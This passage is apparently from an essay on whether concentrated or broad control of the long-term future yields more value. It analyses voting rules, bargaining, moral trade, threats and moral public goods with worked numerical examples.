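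Averaging these scores overwhelmingly favours the safe option, but only because it assumes that every view has the same amount at stake between extinction and the best future. Giving each view the same variance in value across possible futures makes the two options nearly equal. Scaling the views in pairs so that their values match wherever they seem to agree gives the linear view the most at stake and strongly favours the ambitious option. So even someone who gives equal credence to all three views has no obvious answer on whether to take the bet.

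### One peak or two

If value falls away steeply enough, possible futures might cluster near zero or near the best, with little in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this hypothesis Dichotomy. It would support the philosopher Nick Bostrom's advice that people who want to do the most good impartially should focus on avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. If all futures that avoid such a catastrophe were about equally good, there would be little point in trying to improve them.

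The paper considers three possible causes of two peaks, each with different implications for concentrated control. First, every civilisation above some threshold of decency might drift towards the best form of society, in which case it hardly matters who is in charge, provided they clear the threshold. Second, value might have a low ceiling that most surviving civilisations approach. Broad control would then achieve most of what is possible, so a dictator could add little but might ruin a great deal. Third, the best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that only people who pursue them create significant value.

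Only the third makes a gamble on one controller look attractive, and even then the two peaks depend on who has control. A lone controller may well produce them, but if many groups divide the resources, the future can take any value in between. The paper uses this possibility as a general argument against Dichotomy. If a population blended its values into one policy, the result would probably fall in the lower peak. The gamble would then be better on average, as long as its failures were worth at least zero.

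The paper imagines a dictator with permanent control of the world, whose preferences might lead to anything from the worst possible society to the best. The outcome could also fall in between, since even a dictator who wants to do good might spend half the available resources on that and the rest on monuments. Uncertainty makes the peaks in the distribution even less distinct, because someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of outcomes should usually expect a mixture of the two.

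A practical choice about power can depend on whether futures of intermediate value are possible. In one of the paper's examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control and the loss of moral diversity would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If the future without that government would be worth 1 provided humanity survives, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95. Someone convinced that futures are either near-worthless or near-best would ignore the 5% loss and accept the government.

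## Whether collective decisions average values or pick winners

The mediocre middle comes from blending values, but many collective procedures adopt one position whole or divide the resources instead.

Suppose seven voters must decide how strongly the law should protect animals, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their favourite policies are 0, 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. Suppose the voter at 10 is right, and anything short of full protection is worthless. The table compares five procedures. Its last column instead assumes that each step up the scale adds a tenth of the possible value.

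| Procedure | Policy | Value if only 10 counts | Value if each step adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two parties competing for uncertain votes | 4.3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Bargaining over one policy for everyone | 4.1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Giving each voter a seventh of the territory | All seven, side by side | 0.14 for certain | 0.43 for certain |
| Drawing one ballot from a hat | One of the seven | 1 or 0, average 0.14 | Between 0 and 1, average 0.43 |

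### Majority votes on one issue

Duncan Black published the median voter theorem in 1948. As Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, the theorem assumes an odd number of voters, options that lie along a line, and single-peaked preferences. A voter with single-peaked preferences has one favourite point and, of two options on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. Under these assumptions, the median voter's favourite, which is 2 in the example, beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. The voters at 2, 8, 9 and 10 would defeat any proposal for less protection, and those at 0, 0, 1 and 2 would defeat any proposal for more.

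So majority rule picks one voter's position, regardless of how far away the others are. The voters at 8, 9 and 10 could all move to 3 without changing the result. But if the voter at 2 moves to 9, the median rises from 2 to 8, while the mean rises only from 4.3 to 5.3.

In a large electorate, this sensitivity can make broad control as risky as a dictatorship. Suppose millions of people face a yes-or-no choice in which yes leads to the best feasible future, worth 1, and no leads to a worthless one. Either 45% or 55% of them favour yes, with equal probability. If the population divides its resources in proportion to support for each option, the future is worth 0.45 or 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a majority decides for everyone, the future is worth 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single controller drawn at random produces the same gamble as majority rule. The expected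 value is 0.5 in all three cases.

When one side has a clear majority, majority rule makes the outcome more predictable, but that outcome may be bad. If 40% of people have good values, a controller drawn at random has a 40% chance of having good values. The chance that people with good values form a majority is 35% in a randomly drawn council of three and about 2% in a council of 101. This is Condorcet's jury theorem in reverse. If 60% of people have good values, the same councils choose well 65% and 98% of the time. Majority rule is therefore attractive only to someone who thinks good values are common, since it has little chance of a good outcome if they are rare.

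### Several issues at once

The median voter theorem applies only when the options can be placed along a single line, which isn't possible for most important decisions. Dividing resources among seven people involves at least six dimensions, because six of the shares can vary independently. Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, describe how a party could defeat any such division by taking a little from one person and splitting it among the other six, who all vote for the change.

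A series of majority votes can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of the seven starts with 10 units of resources and always votes for whichever plan gives them more:

| Plan | At 0 | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 8 | At 9 | At 10 | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| After one vote | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
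| After two votes | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| After three votes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each plan beats the one before it by four votes to three, but all seven voters would prefer the starting point to the final plan. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that if voters' utilities are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally, such a chain of majority votes can generally connect almost any two options. An agenda-setter who knows what everyone wants and can count on them to vote accordingly could lead the group to almost any outcome. The electorate would still decide every question, but the spread of outcomes would depend on the agenda-setter's values.

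Miller thinks others have exaggerated this chaos. In two dimensions, a median line is one with no more than half the voters on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If its radius is r, a single vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the yolk's centre. The yolk tends to shrink as the electorate grows. In simulations with large electorates, its radius is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, as sampling error is. If a large electorate's opinions form a single broad cluster, an agenda-setter would need a long and conspicuous series of votes to move the outcome far from the middle.

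A very large population can still produce a close gamble between two distant outcomes if it is polarised. In one of Miller's examples, 435 voters form two clusters, with 218 on the left and 217 on the right, much like the contemporary US House of Representatives. The yolk lies against the inner edge of the larger cluster, and moving one voter from left to right flips it to the other side.

Legislatures often avoid cycles by voting on one dimension at a time, which leads to the median position on each. This can work very well in the last section's model, where a wrong answer on any of five factors makes the future worthless. Suppose 60% of a large electorate is right about each factor, independently of the others. Only 8% of individuals are right about all five, so a randomly chosen controller has an 8% chance of producing the best future. Five separate majority votes would almost certainly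 produce the right answer on every factor, even though most voters disagree with some part of the result. If only 40% of voters are right about each factor, the random controller's chance falls to 1%, and the five votes would almost certainly produce the wrong answer on every factor.

### Parties that cannot predict their voters

Elections come closest to averaging when parties are unsure how people will vote. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, two parties promise income transfers to different groups. Voters care about their income, but they also have preferences about things like ideology or a candidate's personality, which the parties can't observe exactly. Each party tries to maximise its expected margin of victory.

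The same reasoning applies to the animal-protection scale. Let uᵢ(x) be how much voter i likes policy x. If party A offers x and party B offers y, A's chance of winning voter i is Fᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)), where Fᵢ rises as A's offer improves relative to B's. In equilibrium both parties offer the same policy, and neither can gain votes on balance by changing it slightly. That requires

Σ fᵢ(0) × uᵢ′(x) = 0,

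where fᵢ(0) measures how quickly the chance of winning voter i rises as the party's offer improves. The same condition picks out the policy that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, with the fᵢ(0) as weights. If the weights are equal, selfish voters and power-seeking parties produce the policy that a utilitarian government would choose. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, adds that this policy is the mean of the voters' favourites if each voter's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance. The seven voters therefore get 4.3.

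Unequal weights favour swing voters, whose support depends most on small changes in policy. Such weights don't easily help a lone idealist. The voter at 10 would need 34 times the weight of each other voter to move the policy to 9, and no finite weight would move it all the way to 10.

This is the kind of broad control that the variance argument assumes. With equal weights, a voter who moves seven points shifts the policy by one, so extreme outcomes require many people to change their minds in the same direction. But Duggan reports that this equilibrium disappears when parties can predict votes almost perfectly. The parties then have to randomise, and on a single dimension almost all of their offers are close to the median. Better polling could therefore move policy from the mean towards the median, even if nobody's values change.

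### Large majorities and the status quo

A mean can also remain the policy under majority rule if changing it requires a large enough majority. Miller describes a theorem by Joseph Greenberg that, with m dimensions, some option is certain to be unbeatable if the required majority exceeds m/(m + 1). This threshold is two thirds for two dimensions, three quarters for three, and close to unanimity for many. Seven people dividing resources need unanimity.

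Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which nothing can beat the mean voter's favourite if a 64% majority is required, however many dimensions there are. Roughly speaking, the conditions rule out a population split into separate camps. The seven voters are split in this way, but with a single issue the mean of 4.3 is still unbeaten under the 64% rule, because at most four of the seven (57%) want to move from it in the same direction.

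However, a policy can survive a challenge without the support it would need to be adopted. If five of the seven votes are needed for change, every policy from 1 to 8 survives once it is in place. Under unanimity, even 10 survives, because the voter at 10 can veto any change. These rules would protect a cruel law in the same way. Supermajority rules reduce the swings of ordinary majority rule, but they give some control to whoever chose the starting policy.

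### Bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed that a fair bargain maximises the product of the parties' gains, with each gain measured against what that party would get if talks broke down. A bargain that leaves anyone with no gain makes the product zero, so everyone gains something.

The outcome of Nash bargaining depends on the voters' preferences. Suppose the seven voters must agree on one policy, and each gains 10 minus the distance between that policy and their favourite. The product of their gains is largest at about 4.1, close to the mean. Now suppose they can divide the territory, and each cares only about how much of it follows their favourite policy. The product is then largest when everyone gets an equal share, with the two voters at 0 pooling theirs. In that case, the future is worth one seventh for certain. Nash bargaining therefore blends the same seven opinions in the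 first case and divides the territory among them in the second.

The outcome of bargaining also depends on each voter's power. Suppose that if talks fail, the voter at 10 gets nothing and each of the others can hold a tenth of the territory by force. The remaining 40% is the gain from agreement, and the bargain splits it equally. The voter at 10 then gets less than 6% of the territory instead of 14%.

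An idealistic minority could also get a much better bargain early than late, even if nobody's underlying values change. Forethought observes that many people might now be quickly satisfied by ordinary goods, which would leave most other resources to those with more ambitious aims. Once everyone is very rich, the same people may want more without limit and demand a larger share.

### Drawing a ballot from a hat

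In a random ballot, everyone ranks the options, one ballot is drawn at random, and its first choice becomes policy for everyone. For the seven voters, this gives a one-in-seven chance of full value, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

Its main attraction is that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because a ballot counts only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. Averaging encourages people to exaggerate. If the seven voters reported numbers and adopted the mean, the voters at 1 and 2 would report 0 and those at 8 and 9 would report 10. The exaggerations happen to cancel here, so the mean would still be 4.3, but it would now reflect how many voters are on each side rather than how far they want to go.

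Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) showed that few voting schemes remove every incentive to lie, even when chance helps decide the result. If voters may rank the options in any order, such a scheme must be a lottery over simpler schemes, each of which either depends on one voter's ranking alone or restricts the outcome to a fixed pair of options. If there are also at least three options and the scheme never chooses one that everybody ranks below another, it must be a lottery over dictators, which draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. The result does not cover majority rule on one issue, which assumes single-peaked preferences. Gibbard did not recommend the random ballot and considered all these schemes "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

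One defect of the random ballot is that every voter may prefer some alternative to it. Suppose each voter's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the policy and their favourite. The random ballot then leaves each of the seven voters 17.3 points more dissatisfied, on average, than a guaranteed policy of 4.3, because 17.3 is the variance of their positions. All seven, including the voter at 10, would vote to replace the random ballot with the compromise, and so eliminate the only chance of a valuable future.

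Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use a similar lottery to help one person choose between moral theories. They imagine a parliament whose delegates represent the theories in proportion to how plausible the person finds them. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives minorities bargaining power they often lack under majority rule. In the seven-voter example, even if the other six all vote for 4.3, a voter at 10 who cares only about full protection can vote for 10 and keep a one-in-seven chance of getting it.

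### Dividing resources, and voting to ban their best use

Division avoids the risk of a random ballot, but it works badly when one group's actions undo another's, or when half-measures are worse than none. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant examine such cases for a single person torn between moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. If that person splits their money equally between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the two gifts may cancel out.

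In another of their cases, ten giraffes and twenty canaries are trapped in separate mineshafts that are about to flood. One theory counts every animal equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe:

| Action | Value if all animals count equally | Value if canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
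| Split the bricks between both | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the bricks kills every animal, so dividing resources is the worst option on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that representatives of the two theories should bargain instead. If both would get zero without an agreement, the Nash product is 128 for blocking neither shaft and 100 for blocking either one, so they would agree to block neither.

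Even when resources are easy to divide, a majority may restrict how a minority uses its share. Forethought warns that voters could ban things that they don't especially value but a minority values highly. Suppose each of the seven voters governs a separate territory, and six of them think full animal protection is slightly ridiculous. They can outlaw it by six votes to one, which lowers the value of the future from one seventh to zero. A 64% rule wouldn't prevent this, since six out of seven is 86%.

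A simple vote counts everyone equally, however much they care. If each of the six gains 0.01 from the ban and the seventh voter loses 1, the ban still passes, even though it does far more harm than good by the voters' own standards. Parties that compete for uncertain votes might reject it, because a voter with that much at stake is more likely to switch sides over it.

Protecting every minority from bans also has a drawback. If another of the seven would use their territory to torture animals, a rule that prevents the majority from outlawing full protection might also prevent it from outlawing the torture. A population that bans whatever seems strange to most people will lose both the very good and the very bad outcomes. To prevent only the very bad ones, it needs some agreement about what is bad, even if there is none about what is best.

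### Whether discussion moderates a group

Groups usually talk before they decide, and talking can change the opinions that a decision procedure combines. In 1961 James Stoner gave management students twelve stories about people choosing between a safe option and a risky one. Each student stated the lowest odds of success at which they would advise taking the risk. The students then discussed each story in groups and agreed on an answer. Twelve of the thirteen groups accepted more risk than their members had on average beforehand.

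Later experiments showed that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean, a more general pattern that psychologists call group polarisation. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969), in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes*, had French secondary-school students discuss their opinions in groups of four. The students began with a mildly favourable view of President de Gaulle and an unfavourable view of Americans, and both views became stronger.

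Political discussion among ordinary citizens can have the same effect. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with about sixty people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado. Ten groups, each from a single city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of the same group also became more alike in their views, which means a higher correlation, r, in the sampling model. If discussion raises r from 0.1 to 0.5, a council of ten falls from about five effective controllers to fewer than two.

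Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, have produced different results. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public, supply balanced briefing materials, and provide moderators for small-group discussions and experts to answer questions. Participants fill in private questionnaires before and after, and don't have to agree on a verdict. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn, 2022) analysed 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 of these polls, and found no strong or routine tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform. In *America in One Room*, a 2019 event for more than 500 American voters, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most.

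The two kinds of study differ in so many ways that it is hard to know which difference matters. Deliberative polls have more varied groups, better information and trained moderators, and they put less pressure on participants to agree. A ruling circle that recruits for loyalty is more like the Colorado groups on most of these points, so discussion would probably make control by a small group even more of a gamble than the group's size implies. A large assembly chosen by lot could be organised like a deliberative poll.

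Whether moderation is an advantage depends on which positions on the scale have value. If discussion draws all seven voters towards the middle, the voter at 10 may give up the only position worth anything. Division and the random ballot would then produce nothing of value either.

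## Trade and compromise between people with different values

When the seven voters in the last section divided their territory equally, the one who wanted full animal protection got it on only a seventh of the land. That voter might do better by trading with the others. Some of them may care only mildly about how they treat animals but a lot about having a coastline. The voter could give them a stretch of coast in return for protecting the animals on their land. Animals would then be protected on more than a seventh of the land, even though nobody had changed their mind about them.

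If trade between people with different values worked on a large scale, many people sharing control of the future could achieve most of the attainable value while still disagreeing about what is valuable. Broad control would then not lead to a mediocre outcome.

### How moral trade works

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and sees nothing wrong with eating meat. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have made this sacrifice for the other's cause alone. Through the trade, Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and Paul's change of diet raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor.

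Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. This includes paying someone to become a vegetarian. The important case for controllers with different values is what Ord calls pure moral trade, in which both parties think the exchange makes the world better.

Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two gifts as a net gain of $500 for their own cause. They should still accept the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for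 their own campaign.

A trade has to leave each party better off than they would be without a deal. Sometimes no simple option does. Two people might each want the other's help with a project, but slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project. Ord points out that they could toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, or one could join the other in return for a donation to a favourite charity. So drawing lots can be part of a bargain that everyone accepts, as well as an alternative to bargaining.

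Ord doubts that moral trade could produce gains as large as those of ordinary trade, partly because it requires more trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to the diet, and also that he would not have given up meat anyway. A contract can help ensure that he keeps to the diet, but it can't help her know what he would have done without the trade. Someone might even start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop.

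Forethought's essay on convergence is more hopeful about a future with superintelligent AI, which could make contracts unbreakable and search for deals with almost no effort. But an unbreakable contract would not show what Paul would have done without it.

### One galaxy for most people and the rest for a few

In the essay's main example, most people hold common-sense values, and for them a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value. A smaller group consists of total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups get a future close to the best possible by their own standards.

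A hypothetical example shows how a small group could gain so much through trade. Suppose the utilitarians have 1% of all control. The majority places 99.9% of the value on the Milky Way and 0.1% on all the other galaxies, and neither group values what the other does with its resources. If they split every galaxy in proportion to their control, the majority gets 99% of what it wants and the utilitarians get 1%. If the utilitarians instead trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's share of every other galaxy, the majority gets 99.9% of what it wants and the utilitarians get almost 100%.

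The utilitarians still need something to offer. If they had a thousandth of all control, they would have only just enough for the swap. With a millionth, they could get at most about a thousandth of the other galaxies, because the majority would value the utilitarians' slice of the Milky Way at no more than that. This would multiply what they have by a thousand and still leave them with very little.

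In this example, the future's value to the utilitarians rises steeply with their first thousandth of control and hardly at all after that. This relationship easily passes OscarD's test for concavity, since 10% of control is barely better for them than 1%. A single controller drawn at random would have a 1% chance of being a utilitarian, so the draw would be worth 0.01 to them, compared with nearly 1 under broad control with trade.

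Groups can also gain from other differences in what they want:

- **Natural resources.** One group may want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.
- **Time.** A group that wants to help people who are alive now might give up a large claim on the distant future for a small one it can use soon.
- **Risk.** Nobody may know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group might swap three galaxies with an even chance of being occupied for one that is certainly free. A group that cares only about expected numbers would then gain half a galaxy on average.

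Forethought mostly imagines this bargaining before widespread settlement, so the groups would be trading claims to places nobody has reached. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, also thinks this would be the easiest time to divide things up. After settlement, representatives from across our supercluster of galaxies would need about 110 million years to send messages to a central congress and receive its decisions, and it would be hard to check that distant regions were keeping their promises.

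### Goods that serve two views at once

Groups that want different things for the same place can sometimes share it. In one of Tomasik's examples, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most habitats. If they fight for total control with equal chances of winning, and each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the expected value for each side is 50.

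They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The ecologists would keep the large animals and some of every species. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this outcome at about 60, which is better than the gamble's average, and both sides would get it for certain.

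Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best use of those resources on one view is nearly worthless on the other. For example, some people might care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom. Working separately, the first group might create blissful beings who know nothing, and the second might create wise beings who feel little. Together they could create beings who are both blissful and wise, which the essay calls a hybrid good.

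A hybrid good is a kind of blend, but it can be almost entirely right on both views because they value different features of the same thing. It therefore need not share the weakness of the blended policies in earlier sections, which were half right about everything.

### When everyone always wants more

In the galaxy example, the majority gave up the distant galaxies for little in return because it had little use for them. People with linear preferences always have a use for more. If two groups both want as many galaxies as possible, and don't mind which ones, neither has any it would give up for little in return. Hybrid goods are then the main remaining source of gains from trade.

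Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains why that gain is limited. If two people each control a galaxy, and one cares about pleasure and the other about freedom, each can get the full value of one galaxy without the other's help. Even if they filled both galaxies with a hybrid good that was perfect on both views, each would get only twice as much. A hundredfold gain would require a good that was nearly the best possible on a hundred different views at once. Large groups can gain more, but only if their members all place some value on the same thing, known as a moral public good.

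The limit of a doubling applies to each group only when their shares are equal. When the shares are unequal, it applies to the two groups' combined value, and the smaller group can gain much more. Suppose the smaller group holds 1% of all resources, and a hybrid good is 95% as good as the best use on both views. The larger group loses 5% of the value of any resources it switches to the hybrid, but it gains if the smaller group switches too. It could switch up to 19% of all resources without ending up worse off, which would raise the smaller group's value from 0.01 to 0.19. If the hybrid is only 60% as good, the smaller group can reach at most 0.015. So if good values are rare, the people who hold them would need a nearly perfect hybrid to gain much. Forethought thinks such a hybrid is unlikely if the best use of resources on each view is something very specific.

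Similar views may be harder to combine than different ones. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob cannot worship both gods at once, so they probably each have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with each other.

A few agents might prefer to gamble even when a fair split is available. Tomasik imagines an agent whose values are convex because it values a happy brain by the square of its size, but he thinks such agents are rare.

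### How much the right values would start with

If the correct moral view is linear and trade adds little, its success depends mostly on the share of resources its supporters hold when bargaining begins. Few people today care about what happens on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. That may change if very rich people start to want more without limit. Some may want thousands of copies of themselves, or want to collect galaxies. Reflection with the help of AI may also lead more people to linear views.

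Forethought's rough guess is that people with altruistic preferences are about ten times as common among those with approximately linear preferences of any kind as in the whole population. For example, if one person in a hundred is an altruist, then about one in ten people with approximately linear preferences is an altruist.

If all the altruists have linear preferences, this guess implies that about a tenth of the population does. *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that everyone else would trade away most of their resources, because they would rather have a guaranteed share near Earth than a larger one far away that might already be occupied. If one person in a hundred is an altruist and everyone starts with an equal share, the altruists would end up with about a tenth of everything after these trades. If one person chosen at random controlled everything instead, the altruists'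 expected share would be only a hundredth.

However, altruists may disagree with one another, in which case the correct view would get only part of that tenth. The guess also has no data behind it, and the essay presents it only as a guess.

### Threats and people who refuse to trade

Bargaining can also destroy value. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. In a moral trade, by contrast, both parties prefer the deal to having no contact with each other.

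MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that groups could modify themselves or make binding commitments to make their threats credible. Alice could bind herself to carry out her threat if Bob refused, even if she would otherwise have no reason to. If she does this and Bob has bound himself never to give in, the animals suffer and nobody gains. The technology that makes promises reliable could therefore make threats more dangerous.

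The damage depends on how heavily bad things count. Suppose people use a fraction t of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit of bads counts w times as much as a unit of goods. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, it is now worth

1 − t − wt.

Forethought considers the case where t is 1%. If goods and bads count equally, the future loses only 0.02 in value. If bads count 50 times as much, the future is worth 0.49, just short of mostly great, and if they count 100 times as much, its value falls below 0. Bads might count for more because a moral view gives extra weight to suffering, or because misery turns out to take far fewer resources to produce than happiness.

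Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values are probably less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Laws already forbid some kinds of blackmail and extortion, but Forethought notes that no legal system rules out every value-destroying threat. It is also unclear whether all groups would accept a system that did. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

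A lone controller would have nobody to threaten or fear. This is an advantage of concentrated control, although it would not stop a controller who wants to cause suffering anyway.

Some people might not trade at all. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics tend to see compromise as betrayal and may find almost any way of life except their own intolerable. The galaxy deal would not satisfy someone who cannot bear how people live in another galaxy. The article also reports a survey of 1,084 people in which some respondents consistently favoured extreme, everlasting punishment for at least 1% of humanity. They made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do with real power, but even a small fraction of these respondents could matter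 on views that weigh suffering heavily.

Less extreme people also have values they refuse to sell. Tomasik notes that an offer of money can make them even less willing to compromise on something sacred, though they may give it up for another sacred value.

### Which views do well

Forethought gives a verdict for each type of moral view, first assuming that people use a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carry out threats, then assuming society prevents such threats. It distinguishes joint aggregation, which subtracts bads from goods before applying any ceiling, from separate aggregation, which values goods and bads independently.

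| If the correct view has | With some threats carried out | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling, joint aggregation, and bads that don't count much more than goods | A mostly great future is likely | Likely |
| A ceiling, joint aggregation, and bads that count much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| A ceiling and separate aggregation | Unlikely, with a value of zero at best | Likely |
| No ceiling, and bads that don't count much more | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is resource-compatible with others | The same |
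| No ceiling, and bads that count much more | Unlikely | Unlikely without resource-compatibility |

The conclusion that the future's value is zero at best assumes that bad things can lower its value at least as much as good things can raise it. If there is no limit on how much bad things can lower its value, the future is probably worse than nothing.

The verdicts for a world without threats may favor separate aggregation slightly too much. People could still cause suffering through indifference or cruelty, and on some of these views even a tiny amount of suffering is enough to spoil the future. Trade could prevent some of it. For example, if most people care little about digital minds but could treat them well at low cost, a minority that does care could pay them to do so. It would be much harder to pay someone to stop if they wanted the suffering for its own sake.

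Broad control can therefore bring the future's value close to 1 on views that are easy to satisfy, as long as bads stay rare or don't count too heavily. On linear views, the future's value is roughly the share of resources that the right people hold after trading, or about 0.1 in the example with one altruist in a hundred. That result is mediocre even though nobody has blended the views, and the first section's bet on a single controller has a higher expected value if its chance of success is better than one in ten.

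The case for broad control is weakest on views where bad outcomes count heavily and threats are common. If threats push the value of the future under broad control below zero, even a dictator who wasted everything would be better. Picking a dictator at random might still be worse than broad control, since it could put a sadist in charge of everything.

In the earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. MacAskill raised that estimate to nearly 10% because of the case for partial agreement followed by trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in their summary that even the claim that the figure is comfortably above 1% sets aside the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering.

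For people who are unsure which moral view is right, Forethought concludes that society should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice, because so many views are vulnerable to them. Forethought also concludes that society should set aside a small fraction of all resources for the views that are easy to satisfy, since very few resources could produce a near-best future according to several of them.

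## How many controllers it takes to fund what is best

Two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible gain little from trade, but a much larger group can gain a lot from a moral public good, even if no one in it cares about that good very much. Forethought defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. An end to factory farming is an example. Clean air is a more familiar kind of public good, because the people who want it also breathe it.

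Milton Friedman wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid for it. People might therefore be willing to give only if everyone else did. Public pressure can get everyone to give in a small community, but Friedman thought this was much harder in a large, impersonal society.

If the best use of distant galaxies is a moral public good, whether anyone funds it can depend on how many people share control.

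### Goods that everyone values a little

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as one of flourishing civilisations. If they decide separately, they all make copies. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

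Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor set out a more detailed model for Forethought in February 2026. Person i's utility is

√xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where xᵢ is what i spends on basic goods such as food and shelter, yᵢ is what i spends on copies or other projects that only i values, and g is what everybody together spends on the shared good. The first term is concave and the other two are linear. With $100 trillion to spend and a world of 10 billion people, the model gives these results:

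| Who decides | Basic goods | Personal projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each row follows from how much utility one more dollar adds. A dollar spent on personal projects always adds 0.025 to a person's utility. A dollar spent on basic goods adds more than that until the person has spent $400 on them, while a dollar spent on the shared good adds only five trillionths. The ruler therefore buys $400 of basic goods and spends everything else on personal projects. If ten billion people have $10,000 each and decide separately, each of them does the same.

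When they decide together, each person who gives up a dollar gets $10 billion of the shared good, because everyone else gives up a dollar too. That adds 0.05 to the person's utility, twice as much as spending the dollar on personal projects. Each person now does best by spending only the first $100 on basic goods and the rest on the shared good. This raises each person's utility from 260 to 505, so even these rather selfish people are better off giving up their personal projects altogether.

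Everyone in the example values a dollar of personal projects five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, so at least five billion people have to take part before the deal benefits any of them. Spending on the shared good rises abruptly at that point. If four billion people divided the same $100 trillion, they would spend nothing on it, while six billion would spend about 98% of the total on it.

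Nobody knows what the real ratio would be. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. In a later essay on moral diversity, Forethought uses a range from one to a million and assumes the ratio is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step. On that assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of controllers adds one-sixth to the chance that there are enough to fund the shared good, so ten controllers have a one-in-six chance of being enough, a thousand have an even chance, and a million are certain to be enough.

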